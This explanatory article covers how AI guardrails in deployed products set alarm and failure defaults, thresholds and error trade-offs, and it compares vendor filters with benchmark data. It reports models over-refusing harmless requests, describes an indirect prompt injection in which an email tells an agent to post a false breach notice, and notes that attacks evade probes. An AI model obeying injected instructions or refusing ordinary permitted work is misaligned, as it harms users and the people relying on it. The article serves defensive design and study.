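# Fail-closed and fail-open defaults for AI guardrails in deployed products

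## What an AI guardrail does and which defaults it has

An AI guardrail is a check, separate from the main AI model, on that model's inputs, outputs or actions. Companies that build chatbots, coding tools and other products on large language models add guardrails to keep harmful material away from users and to stop attackers from taking control of the model. Some vendors call them "safety filters" or "content filters". A guardrail is often a machine-learning model itself, and it makes mistakes. It can also crash or finish too late to be useful.

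Whoever designs the product has to choose two defaults in advance. The alarm default is what the product does when the guardrail flags something. The product might block the request, hand it to a less capable model, deliver the answer with a flag attached, send it to a human reviewer, or let it pass. The failure default is what the product does when the guardrail returns no usable verdict. The product fails closed if it stops the request at that point and fails open if it lets the request continue unchecked.

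### The path of a request

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. The assistant is an agent, meaning a model that can use tools, in this case the mailbox and the company blog. In Foundry, its service for running AI models and agents, Microsoft offers four points at which a guardrail can check such a request:

1. User input: the employee's prompt, before it reaches the main model.
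2. Tool call: the action the agent proposes (opening the mailbox) and the data it would send to the tool.
3. Tool response: the emails that come back.
4. Output: the finished summary, before the employee sees it.

A plain chatbot has only the prompt check and the answer check. Documentation from Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, explains why it needs both. A blocked prompt never reaches the main model, which saves the cost of running it, but a clean prompt can still lead to a bad answer, such as one with made-up personal data.

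Some checks run before the main model and others run at the same time. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails software library describes a "preflight" stage that runs before the model and an "input" stage that runs alongside it, so the model may already be writing when the input check flags a problem. Speed is a constraint because each check can add delay. Microsoft estimates 50 to 100 milliseconds per checkpoint. Cloudflare, which runs a gateway between applications and AI models, puts the delay at about 500 milliseconds per request with the classifier Llama Guard 3 8B. Output checks are more complicated with streaming, where the user sees the answer as the model writes it. Microsoft releases the text in segments until the filter finds something harmful, so a user can end up with only the first part of an answer.

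A guardrail also checks only what it has been configured to check. In Foundry, an agent's guardrail replaces that of the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, an agent's guardrail scans the user's query and the final answer for violence, but not what passes between the agent and its tools. Similarly, Microsoft says the scan for hidden instructions in documents works on documents that the developer has marked with special delimiters, so it misses an email inserted into the prompt without them.

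### From text to score, verdict and action

Each check uses a classifier (a model that sorts content into categories) to compute a score. Microsoft's classifier rates a text separately for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each on a scale from 0 to 7. Microsoft defines the score as a measure of how severe the consequences of showing the content would be, and groups neighbouring scores in pairs to give four severity levels. The table paraphrases Microsoft's example texts for self-harm and shows what the standard setting does with each.

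| Severity level | Score | Example text | Standard setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0–1 | A remark that bingeing and purging can be a warning sign | Passes |
| Low | 2–3 | A person with thoughts of self-harm asks for advice after a friend's suicide | Passes |
| Medium | 4–5 | An insult that tells the reader to kill themselves | Blocks |
| High | 6–7 | Praise of suicide that names a method | Blocks |

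Other vendors' scores can mean something different. OpenAI's Moderation API, a separate checking service, returns a number between 0 and 1 for each category. According to *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*, a page on Microsoft's support site, the number is the model's confidence that the text breaks OpenAI's policy, and developers should not treat it as a probability. A text can score high on confidence but low on severity, for example when a classifier is nearly certain that it is mildly insulting. A developer who reuses one system's threshold in the other will therefore get meaningless results.

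A guardrail counts content as harmful when the content's score is above a threshold or, in Microsoft's case, at or above it. According to documentation from June 2026, Microsoft's default threshold is Medium for all four categories, for both prompts and answers. Content at medium or high severity therefore triggers the filter, while content at low or safe severity does not. By default, text models also have yes-or-no detectors for attempts to break the model's rules and for answers that reproduce protected text or code.

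Customers can change the threshold. At Low, the filter catches content rated low, medium or high in severity. At High, it catches only content rated high. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off or to have it label content without blocking any. A developer who tightens the self-harm threshold from Medium to Low, perhaps to protect vulnerable users, will block a grieving person's plea for help, as the second row of the table shows.

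The last step is the action, which the verdict alone does not determine. In Microsoft's configuration template, the threshold and the instruction to block are separate fields. The sample template turns blocking on for nearly everything but sets it to "false" for answers that match public source code, so those answers go out with a label. The response to the developer also reports the severity level in one field and whether the filter acted on it in another.

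The setting names have caused confusion. A Low threshold is the strictest because it catches the most, but Microsoft labels Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive" beside definitions that imply the reverse. Kumar (2025), in *Azure AI Foundry content filtering documentation does not match content filtering UI*, described spending four hours with Microsoft's support staff, who advised setting the filters to high to let more content through. Kumar tried this, and the filter blocked more. In the control panel of the time, "high" apparently meant the amount of blocking, while in the documentation it meant the severity of the content. A developer can therefore get the alarm default backwards without noticing, so running a few test prompts is more reliable than going by the label.

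### A filter's block and a model's refusal

Developers also train the main model to decline certain requests, which it does in the text of its answer. This looks much like a guardrail's refusal to the user, but it is a different event for the developer. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for programmers who use the company's Claude models, distinguishes the two. When a classifier stops an answer, the response carries the stop reason "refusal" and a policy category such as "cyber". When Claude itself declines, the response is ordinary text.

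Anthropic also calls a classifier's block a "refusal", so the word doesn't distinguish it from the model's own refusal. Vendors also report blocks differently. Microsoft's system returns error code 400 for a blocked prompt. Anthropic returns code 200, which means success, when a classifier blocks, and warns that monitoring built only on error rates will miss it.

Whether the guardrail or the model refused a request matters because changing a threshold affects only the guardrail. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, complained of apologetic refusals to harmless requests, including medical appointment booking and features for a job portal. The filters for violence and self-harm were already at their loosest ordinary setting. The wording suggests that the model was refusing, since a filter's block on a prompt would have produced an error code,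 but the people who replied disagreed about the cause. One pointed to a built-in safety layer that customers cannot configure. A Microsoft staff member thought that GPT-5.4 models were more restrictive than GPT-5.1 or 5.2. The problem went away when Mujtaba moved the service to another data-centre region, but nobody in the thread established why.

A model's refusal also differs from a guardrail because it has no failure default of its own. The refusal is part of the model's answer, so if the model is down, there is no answer, whereas a separate guardrail can go down while the model keeps working.

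### Strict on alarms, lax on failures

A product that blocks content when its guardrail raises an alarm often keeps running when the guardrail itself breaks. Microsoft's filter blocks content rated medium or high, but if the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, as Microsoft documented in November 2025. OpenAI's library has the same combination. According to OpenAI's *Tripwires*, a detected violation blocks execution by default. A guardrail that cannot run, for example because the settings name a model that does not exist, returns the same "not triggered" value as a guardrail that found nothing wrong. OpenAI also offers a strict mode, in which such a failure raises an error.

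The opposite combination also exists. Penserai, which publishes a small gateway for automated actions, gives developers separate settings for what happens when a check flags something and when the check itself fails. Its sample check for personal data does not block what it flags and names compliance review as the destination. If the checker fails, the gateway denies the action by default. This can make sense because reviewers can only look at what a working checker has flagged. Cloudflare instead ties the failure default to the setting for flagged content. If a customer has set a category to "flag" and the checker does not respond, Cloudflare lets requests proceed unevaluated.

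| | Fails open | Fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Blocks on an alarm** | Microsoft's standard filter; OpenAI's library as delivered | OpenAI's library in strict mode |
| **Lets flagged content continue** | Cloudflare's gateway, category set to "flag" | Penserai's gateway, alarm blocking switched off |

The term "fail-safe" is unreliable for comparing products because it has conflicting meanings. OpenAI uses "Fail-Safe Mode" for the setting that lets a request continue when a guardrail breaks, and "Fail-Secure Mode" for the one that raises an error. In security engineering, "fail-safe defaults" has long meant refusing access unless there is a reason to grant it. Two engineers who agree that their product must be fail-safe could therefore build opposite things. "Fail open" and "fail closed" are less likely to be misunderstood because they describe what happens to the request.

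### False positives and false negatives

Even a guardrail that never crashes will sometimes be wrong. It can treat harmless content as harmful (a false positive) or let harmful content through (a false negative).

Müller (2025) described false positives in clinical notes in *Azure OpenAI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum. Müller's company was extending its dictation software for doctors to psychologists and psychiatrists, whose notes must record whether a patient is at risk. The filter blocked phrases such as "no self-injury intentions". Custom filter settings did not help, and a request for an exemption had brought no visible change. The software could not write up real therapy sessions, and the company was considering another provider. A Microsoft staff member acknowledged in reply that the system cannot inherently tell a clinical assessment from an expression of intent.

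By Microsoft's own definitions, the error here was in the score rather than the threshold. The company lists medical use of self-harm terms under "safe", a level that its filter never blocks. Loosening the threshold can let through content that the classifier has rated slightly too high, but not a routine note that it has rated among the worst material.

The assistant with access to the mailbox and the company blog can illustrate a false negative. In an indirect attack, an outsider hides an instruction in a document. Microsoft's example is text that tells the AI system to announce on the company blog that the company's security has been breached. If the guardrail misses that text in an email and the agent obeys it, customers will read about a breach that never happened. The employee, who only wanted a summary, may not know about the announcement until customers mention it.

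Both kinds of error can vary with language. Microsoft trained and tested its text classifiers for the four harm categories in eight languages and warns that detection accuracy and false positive rates may differ in other languages.

It can be hard to tell from the outside which error a change has produced. In early 2026, a customer posting as jaehyung1.lee noticed that Microsoft's filter had begun giving lower severity ratings to content it previously blocked and letting it through. The customer asked whether the filter had become more accurate or less sensitive. Severity ratings would drop in either case, so someone has to read the content and judge whether it was harmful.

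## Weighing false alarms against missed harm

Moving a guardrail's threshold trades one kind of error for the other, so the designer has to decide how many false alarms to accept to prevent one miss. Decision theory turns this into a short calculation, which is useful as long as its inputs are roughly right.

### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful. Suppose that blocking a harmless request costs C_false, letting a harmful one through costs C_miss, and correct decisions cost nothing. The costs need not be in money. Blocking is a mistake only when the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. The expected cost of letting the request pass is p × C_miss. Blocking is better when

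p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%. The product should then block a request that is 98% likely to be harmless. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

The rule comes from cost-sensitive decision theory, which deals with choices where some mistakes are worse than others. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version that also counts gains and losses from correct decisions. In one of its examples, a bank checks card payments for fraud. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing an honest one loses $20, because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving an honest one earns 2% of it. On these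 figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 3.8%, but a $50 payment only if it is above about 23%. By the same logic, a guardrail should have a lower blocking threshold for categories of content that can do more damage.

Elkan also warns that all costs must be measured from the same starting point. If a company counts a lost fee as a cost of blocking a harmless request and also counts the same fee as a benefit of allowing the request, it doubles the cost of a false alarm, and the 1% threshold rises to almost 2%.

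Guard models (language models trained to work as guardrails) often block at a score of 0.5. Even if the score were a true probability, this would be right only when a miss is no worse than a false alarm. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, suggests that 0.5 is often a poor choice for other reasons too. On these tests, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B had their highest F1 scores at a threshold of around 0.1. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful content caught, but ignores how bad each kind of error is. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) also notes that the threshold with the best F1 may not minimise harmful answers at an acceptable rate of refusals.

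### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

Suppose a product handles 1,000,000 messages, 100 of which are harmful. Its guardrail catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful messages | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | about 5,000 |
| No alarm | 5 | about 994,900 |

About 1.9% of the alarms are correct, so the guardrail blocks roughly 53 harmless messages for each harmful one it stops. Blocking on every alarm therefore makes sense only if missing a harmful message is more than about 53 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

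A better catch rate would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct. That share would be 2% even if the guardrail caught all 100 harmful messages. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% would raise it to 16%.

Security engineers faced this problem long before AI guardrails existed. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered software that searches computer logs for break-ins. In the example, there are 1,000,000 log records and two break-ins a day, and each break-in leaves traces in ten records. Even software that caught every trace would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected a security officer to start ignoring the alarms at that point, even if there were few enough to investigate them all. The evidence came from studies of operators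 in places like power stations and paper mills, since nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security.

The base rate also changes what a score means. A classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts may correctly give a message a 90% probability of being harmful in that mixture, or odds of 9 to 1. In traffic where harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, the odds fall to 9 in 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. With a 1% threshold, the product should let the message pass. Elkan gives the general formula for this correction, which assumes that the proportions have changed but harmful and harmless messages each look the same as before.

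The designer may not know the base rate. Partly for this reason, *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) evaluates guard models at the usual 0.5 threshold. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" explain a text, then converts the result into a probability on the assumption that both labels are equally common.

The weights given to error rates can differ greatly from the weights they imply for individual errors. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose thresholds for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave the false positive rate on ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and the miss rate a weight of 5, because attacks are very rare. (The false positive rate on harmless questions that resemble attacks got a weight of 2, since an occasional false alarm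 there was acceptable.) One percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic affects far more requests than one percentage point of misses, so a single miss can still count for much more than a single false alarm. If 1 request in 10,000 were an attack, the weights would imply that a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm on ordinary traffic.

The same applies to the Youden index, one of two methods in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) for setting a threshold. Because the index gives both error rates equal weight, using it at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 means treating a miss as about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

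### Adding a third action

Falling back to a less capable model gives a product a third option for doubtful requests, besides passing or blocking them. The table uses invented numbers for how bad each outcome is, with a false alarm counted as 1.

| Action | Cost if harmless | Cost if harmful | Expected cost at p = 0.1% | At p = 1% | At p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
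| Fallback | 0.2 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 1.18 |
| Block | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The expected loss is 100p for passing, 0.2 × (1 − p) + 10p = 0.2 + 9.8p for fallback, and 1 − p for blocking. Passing and fallback have equal expected loss at p = 0.2/90.2, about 0.22%, and fallback and blocking do at p = 0.8/10.8, about 7.4%. Passing is therefore best when p is below 0.22%, fallback when it is between 0.22% and 7.4%, and blocking when it is above 7.4%.

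Without fallback to the weak model, the product would switch from passing requests to blocking them at a 0.99% chance of harm. Adding fallback makes the product stricter with some requests and more lenient with others. A request with a 0.5% chance of being harmful now goes to the weak model instead of the strong one, while a request with a 5% chance goes to the weak model instead of being blocked.

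Fallback to a weaker model isn't always worth adding as a third option. In this example, fallback inconveniences a harmless user 20% as much as a block does, and a harmful request does 10% as much damage as it would with the strong model. If these two harms are the only ones counted, fallback is useful only when the two percentages add up to less than 100%. If a harmful request could still do 85% of the damage with the weaker model, the total would be 105%, and the product should only pass or block requests.

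The idea of a third option goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which analysed pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify an item. Chow's model assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer and a smaller penalty, c, to declining. The system should decline whenever the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds c. For two classes, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes this rule as two cut-offs, at c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the system declines whenever p is between 20% and 80%.

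The fallback example has two cut-offs too, but they are not symmetrical around 50% because a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. The cost of fallback also depends on whether the request was harmful, while in Chow's model declining always costs the same. Human review would be closer to Chow's model if every review cost the same. If that cost were 0.5 and the other costs were unchanged, the product should send requests to the reviewer when p is between 0.5% and 50%, assuming the reviewer always decides correctly.

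A system can also use two cut-offs to decide when to run a better but more expensive check. Kramár and colleagues tested a system that starts with a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal signals and costs very little to run. Requests with low probe scores pass, those with high scores trigger an alarm, and a full language model judges the ones in between. They found that the probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty was large enough that the ranking could change.

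### How errors add up over sessions and filters

A per-message false positive rate understates how often a regular user encounters false alarms. If each message has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, about 4.9% of 50-message sessions will have at least one (1 − 0.999^50). For an agent that makes many tool calls, one interruption may stop the whole task.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A therapist who dictates notes about self-harm will trigger the same mistake repeatedly, while someone who asks for recipes may never see it. The average number of false alarms per session stays the same, but fewer people get them, and each of those people gets many more. Session figures that assume independence can therefore overstate how many users are affected and understate how badly.

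False alarms also add up when a product has several filters and each one can block on its own. Five independent filters that each stop 2% of harmless requests will together stop 9.6% of them (1 − 0.98^5). To keep the total at 2%, each filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.4%. The benefit is that an attack has to get past all five. If each filter independently caught only 60% of attacks, together they would catch 99%.

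A designer can instead require one filter to confirm another's alarm. Two independent filters, each with a 2% false positive rate, would then stop only 0.04% of harmless requests. But if each catches 95% of harmful requests, the pair catches about 90%, because an attacker has to evade only one of them.

Anthropic uses a chain of this kind against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the first filter's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their test data. The filter can tolerate many false alarms because it only sends exchanges on to a more accurate filter. In one version, the first filter sent on about 10% of traffic. A later version flagged 0.05% of production traffic overall in a trial where it blocked nothing.

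Misses also add up over repeated attempts. If a guardrail catches 95% of attempts, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. This is a reason to judge the whole conversation or account as well as each message. *Conf-Guard* (2026) describes a detector for attacks spread over several messages. The detector's threshold is set using whole conversations, and it comes with a statistical guarantee. When the researchers left three of their 13 attack strategies out of the calibration data, the guarantee sometimes failed, although the detector remained fairly robust.

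### Where the calculation can go wrong

The threshold rule needs a probability, and many guardrails don't supply a reliable one. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is called the expected calibration error. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average gap was 14.4 percentage points for prompts and 11.4 for answers, and the models tended to be overconfident.

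Newer models are better, though perhaps not good enough for this purpose. Lek and colleagues reported an average gap of 8.75 points for LLaDA-Guard and 13.84 for Qwen3Guard, even though Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones. In the example with fallback, fallback is the best option only within a range about 7.2 points wide. The gap near those cut-offs could be larger than the average or much smaller. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites work showing that a low average error does not limit the real risk, because it does not show which scores are wrong. Adding a second model to judge the first model's verdicts does not remove the problem. The best such model tested in *CorrectGuard* (2026) had an average gap of 20.6 points on new data.

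A designer can avoid probabilities by trying many thresholds on labelled examples and choosing the one with the lowest total cost. Elkan recommends a similar approach for classifiers that rank examples well but give extreme probabilities. This method works only if the examples resemble real traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds to give 5% false positives on curated prompts, then applied them to prompts from real users. For MTK, a detector that reads a model's internal signals, the false positive rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. Resetting the thresholds with real users' prompts lowered the rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but MTK then caught fewer attacks. On Llama-2, average detection across 12 types of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%.

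The choice of harmful test prompts also matters. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* found that prompts from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, scored so high that the filter stopped nearly all of them at a wide range of thresholds. The harmful prompts in another set, XSTest, were harder to recognise, so the threshold made more difference. A company that tested only on AdvBench could conclude that its choice of threshold hardly mattered.

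Even with perfect probabilities, the formula leaves out who is harmed by each error. If a filter blocks a psychologist's notes, the psychologist loses time and a patient may get a worse record. If it misses a fraudulent email, the recipient bears the loss. The company that sets the threshold mostly notices the effects on itself, such as complaints and lost customers. *TWGuard* (2026), which draws on experience with a deployed guardrail, reports that false positives can make the product substantially worse for users and raise maintenance costs. In Elkan's bank example, the $20 cost of refusing an honest payment is likewise the bank's estimate of its own loss, and a traveller who cannot pay for a hotel room may lose much more. Counting everyone's losses would be fairer, but the threshold with the lowest total could still leave one profession with a product that doesn't work.

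Rare disasters also make the threshold hard to set, because C_miss is an average over very unequal outcomes. Suppose an ordinary miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, but one miss in a million leads to a disaster a billion times as bad as a false alarm. The disaster adds 1,000 to C_miss, and the threshold falls from about 1% to 0.09%. If the chance of disaster is really 1 in 100,000, the threshold should be about 0.01%. If it is 1 in 10 million, the threshold should be about 0.5%. A company is unlikely to have enough data to tell these cases apart, so the threshold it applies to every user depends on a guess about the rarest outcome.

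Testing helps little with events this rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same cost-ratio reasoning to the decision to release a model. In its example, a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. If the harm would show up in 1 test in 100, the regulator needs at least 915 tests without a failure. At 1 in 10,000, the regulator needs at least 92,097, which is beyond existing practice according to the paper.

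Finally, users respond to the guardrail. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.6% of short, direct requests for help with cyberattacks, but 42.5% after another AI model had rewritten such requests as part of a story. *Confidently Wrong* also cites studies in which deployed filters missed more attacks over the months as the attacks evolved. Honest users may reword their requests or leave. If they leave and attackers stay, the base rate of harmful requests rises and the old threshold is no longer right. Correcting for the new base rate is not enough if the attacks have also changed.

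### Expected cost or a fixed rule for catastrophic misuse

These problems are worst where the stakes are highest, so it is unclear whether to use expected costs at all for requests such as help with a biological weapon. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models uses expected costs for some decisions and not for others. It guides the model's own decisions, including refusals, but guardrail designers face a similar choice.

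The argument for minimizing expected cost starts from the fact that many people use the same product. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and to choose the best response to all of them. If they ask which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed, Claude can answer, because most are probably curious or worried about safety and the information is easy to find. For some tasks, the constitution says Claude should decline even if only one user in a million could use the help to harm others. Under the threshold rule, that is right if a miss is at least about a million times as bad as a false alarm, which is plausible for a weapon that could kill thousands of people. Expected cost can therefore justify a very strict filter without a special rule. It also counts the harm of refusing, consistent with Anthropic's statement that an unhelpful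 answer is never automatically safe.

The argument for a fixed rule is that nobody knows the likelihood of each kind of error, or the harm it would do, well enough to judge these cases individually. An attacker can also manipulate a case-by-case judgement, for instance by pretending to be a vaccine researcher so that the request seems less likely to be harmful. A fixed rule gives the same result whatever the cover story. In its announcement of the constitution, Anthropic says such rules can make a model's behaviour more predictable, transparent and testable, and it keeps them for some especially high-stakes cases. It also acknowledges that people can apply rules badly in unforeseen situations. A fixed rule can also block a real vaccine researcher. Under the constitution, the model should still refuse to provide content that would give real help to someone trying to cause mass deaths, even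 when the person asking probably has a legitimate purpose.

Even with a fixed rule, however, a guardrail needs a threshold. The rule may forbid help with biological weapons, but a classifier has to recognise such help, and its confidence will vary from text to text. *Beyond Red-Teaming* describes a strict solution, which sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example so that the filter misses none of them. The filter could still miss attacks outside the data, and a single oddly worded example with a very low score could make it block a large amount of harmless content.

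Anthropic's weapons filters show how a company can combine the two approaches. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of the more accurate filter so that, used alone, it would flag 0.1% of a collection of real chatbot conversations. The prohibition on weapons help is fixed, but the company still limits how many ordinary requests it will block to enforce it. Setting that limit means weighing false alarms against missed harm, even without assigning a numerical value to a catastrophe.

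## Blocking and the cost of false alarms

By default, Microsoft's and OpenAI's guardrails block whatever they flag. When the alarm is false, someone with a harmless request gets an error, an empty answer or a partial answer. The harm depends on how often the filters are wrong and whether their mistakes are spread across all users or repeatedly affect the same people.

### What a block looks like

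A product usually reaches its AI model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Microsoft documents what the product receives when the filter blocks something. The developer decides what to show the user, so the last column gives the likely result if the developer does nothing special to handle the block.

| What triggers the filter | What the program receives | What the user probably sees |
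|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Error code 400 with the label "content_filter" | An error message |
| An answer sent in one piece | Code 200 with the label "content_filter", usually without any text | An empty answer |
| A streamed answer | Code 200 and the segments already released, with the label on the last one | An answer that breaks off |
| One of several alternative answers | Code 200, with the label only on the filtered answer | The other answers |

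Microsoft charges for checking a prompt even if it blocks the prompt. If it stops an answer midway, it also charges for what the model had already written.

A program that treats all errors alike will handle a blocked prompt as if the service had broken down. *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction* (Rota, 2026) describes a voice assistant that answers patients' questions about vaccination from public health sources. It could answer "Are vaccines safe?" and "Do they contain poisons?". But when a patient who had heard that vaccines cause autism asked whether this was true, the filter returned error 400, and the program unexpectedly switched to its fallback routine. The assistant therefore failed on a question where a correction would have been especially useful.

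Nobody in the thread established why the filter blocked the question. The error Rota quoted did not specify a category, and Microsoft's published list of categories does not include medical misinformation. A volunteer moderator suggested rewriting such questions in neutral clinical language before sending them to the model. This might work, but the developer would have to predict which questions the filter will block and build a second system to detect them.

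The label on a truncated answer can also be misleading. Eley (2024), in *Why does the chat completion API response stop early*, reported that streamed answers stopped early after a custom filter was added in asynchronous mode, which sends text out while the filter is still checking it. The answers were labeled "stop", which normally means that the model has finished, so the program could not tell from the label that part of the answer was missing. The answers were complete in the default mode. Eley saw the problem only when the model was also using custom data from a search service, so the filter may not have been the only cause.

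Blocking an agent can prevent it from taking an action that would have helped. In *Handling or Disabling Content Filters for Medical Use Case in Agents Service*, Elhanafy (2025) describes building a medical agent to detect signs of self-harm and call a special tool in response. Even with the self-harm filter at its lowest blocking level, the agent sometimes did not call the tool as instructed, and sometimes its run ended as "incomplete". Only the incomplete runs look like blocks. The accepted reply recommended checking the patient's message with a separate classifier and, if it found signs of self-harm, calling the tool without involving the model.

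### How often models refuse harmless requests

Researchers first studied over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, in models rather than in separate filters. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) summarises the early work. XSTest, a set of 250 handwritten safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, showed that models often refused because of particular words rather than the meaning of the request. OR-Bench extended the idea to 80,000 prompts in ten categories.

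Leading models now rarely refuse the prompts in these older tests. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026, including Opus 5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed, and Jordan recorded blocks by the companies' filters separately. The classic over-refusal sets were "close to saturated", so they are no longer very useful for comparing these models.

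The models still refused many other prompts. Jordan sampled every refused prompt outside the harmful set four more times, which took 18,072 conversations. This implies about 4,500 refusals in roughly 42,000 attempts, or 11%. That isn't an over-refusal rate, because 1,149 of the prompts were on controversial subjects, where declining may be reasonable. But a model can do well on XSTest and still refuse many requests outside the harmful set.

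Explaining the purpose of a request can make a model more likely to refuse it. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* tested small models that an organisation can run on its own computers, and found that they refused more when the prompt described a criminal-law setting, including when it invoked legal authority. The paper also cites a cybersecurity study in which explicit authorisation led to more refusals. A court clerk who explains why a question about a violent crime is legitimate may therefore be more likely to be refused than someone who just asks it. Larger models may behave differently.

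### False alarms and misses in commercial filters

Tests of a model are weak evidence about a separate filter, which has its own training and thresholds. The most useful tests of filters measure both false positives and misses for the same system, because a filter can eliminate false positives by never raising an alarm, or misses by blocking everything.

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the guardrails of three major cloud platforms without naming them. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products. Its researchers turned on every safety filter at its strictest setting, then sent each platform 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety measures). The table shows what the input filters blocked.

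| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked | Jailbreaks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.1%) | 65 (53%) |
| 2 | 6 (0.6%) | 112 (91%) |
| 3 | 131 (13.1%) | 114 (92%) |

Platform 3 stopped two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but raised 125 more false alarms. Of its 131 false alarms, 95 were on mathematics questions and 25 were on requests to review code. All the false alarms from the other two platforms' input filters were also on code review requests. A company selling mathematics tutoring on Platform 3 would probably have a false alarm rate well above 13%, while a recipe site might have hardly any false alarms.

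Unit 42 finished these tests before 10 March 2025, so the platforms may have changed since. Less strict settings would presumably have produced fewer false alarms and more misses. The jailbreaks were also hard ones, because the researchers chose those that had already worked on a model.

Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, used real incidents instead. They collected 68 published conversations in which a chatbot had misbehaved, and rewrote the chatbot's side of each one to produce a safe version. They then ran ten moderation systems on both sets, along with three general-purpose language models that had instructions to look for the paper's ten types of hazard. These are some of the results:

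| System | Unsafe conversations caught (of 68) | Safe versions flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 8 (12%) | 0 |
| Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
| LlamaGuard with PromptGuard | 29 (43%) | 12 (18%) |
| Lakera | 38 (56%) | 33 (49%) |
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with instructions | 60 (88%) | 3 (4%) |

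The paper's own false positive rate column has different percentages because it divides false alarms by all alarms rather than by all safe conversations.

More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation, which a filter for hate or violence is not built to detect. This partly explains why the dedicated systems caught so few incidents. The language models were told which hazards to look for and could read the whole conversation, though they are slower and more expensive to run. Le Jeune and colleagues warn that the dataset is too small to treat as a quantitative benchmark. A difference of three or four conversations between two systems means little, but the gap between 1 false alarm and 35 is too large to be chance.

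Microsoft's filter did much worse in a broader test. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails on more than 100,000 generated examples based on over 150 safety policies. Azure Content Safety caught 12.7% of the harmful examples about messaging platforms, 0.3% of those about law and none of those about finance. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail caught 27.9%, 33.1% and 53.0%, respectively. None of Microsoft's four main text categories covers financial crime, so text about insider trading would normally pass. These low figures give a bank reason to add another check, because lowering a violence filter's threshold would not help detect fraud.

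Kang and colleagues conclude that guardrails tend to limit false alarms by letting more unsafe content through. On average in the social media tests, guardrails caught only 47.9% of the unsafe content, and 70.1% of the content they flagged was unsafe. In a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, a single filter with these averages would still flag about 20% of the safe ones.

### Tests of open guard models

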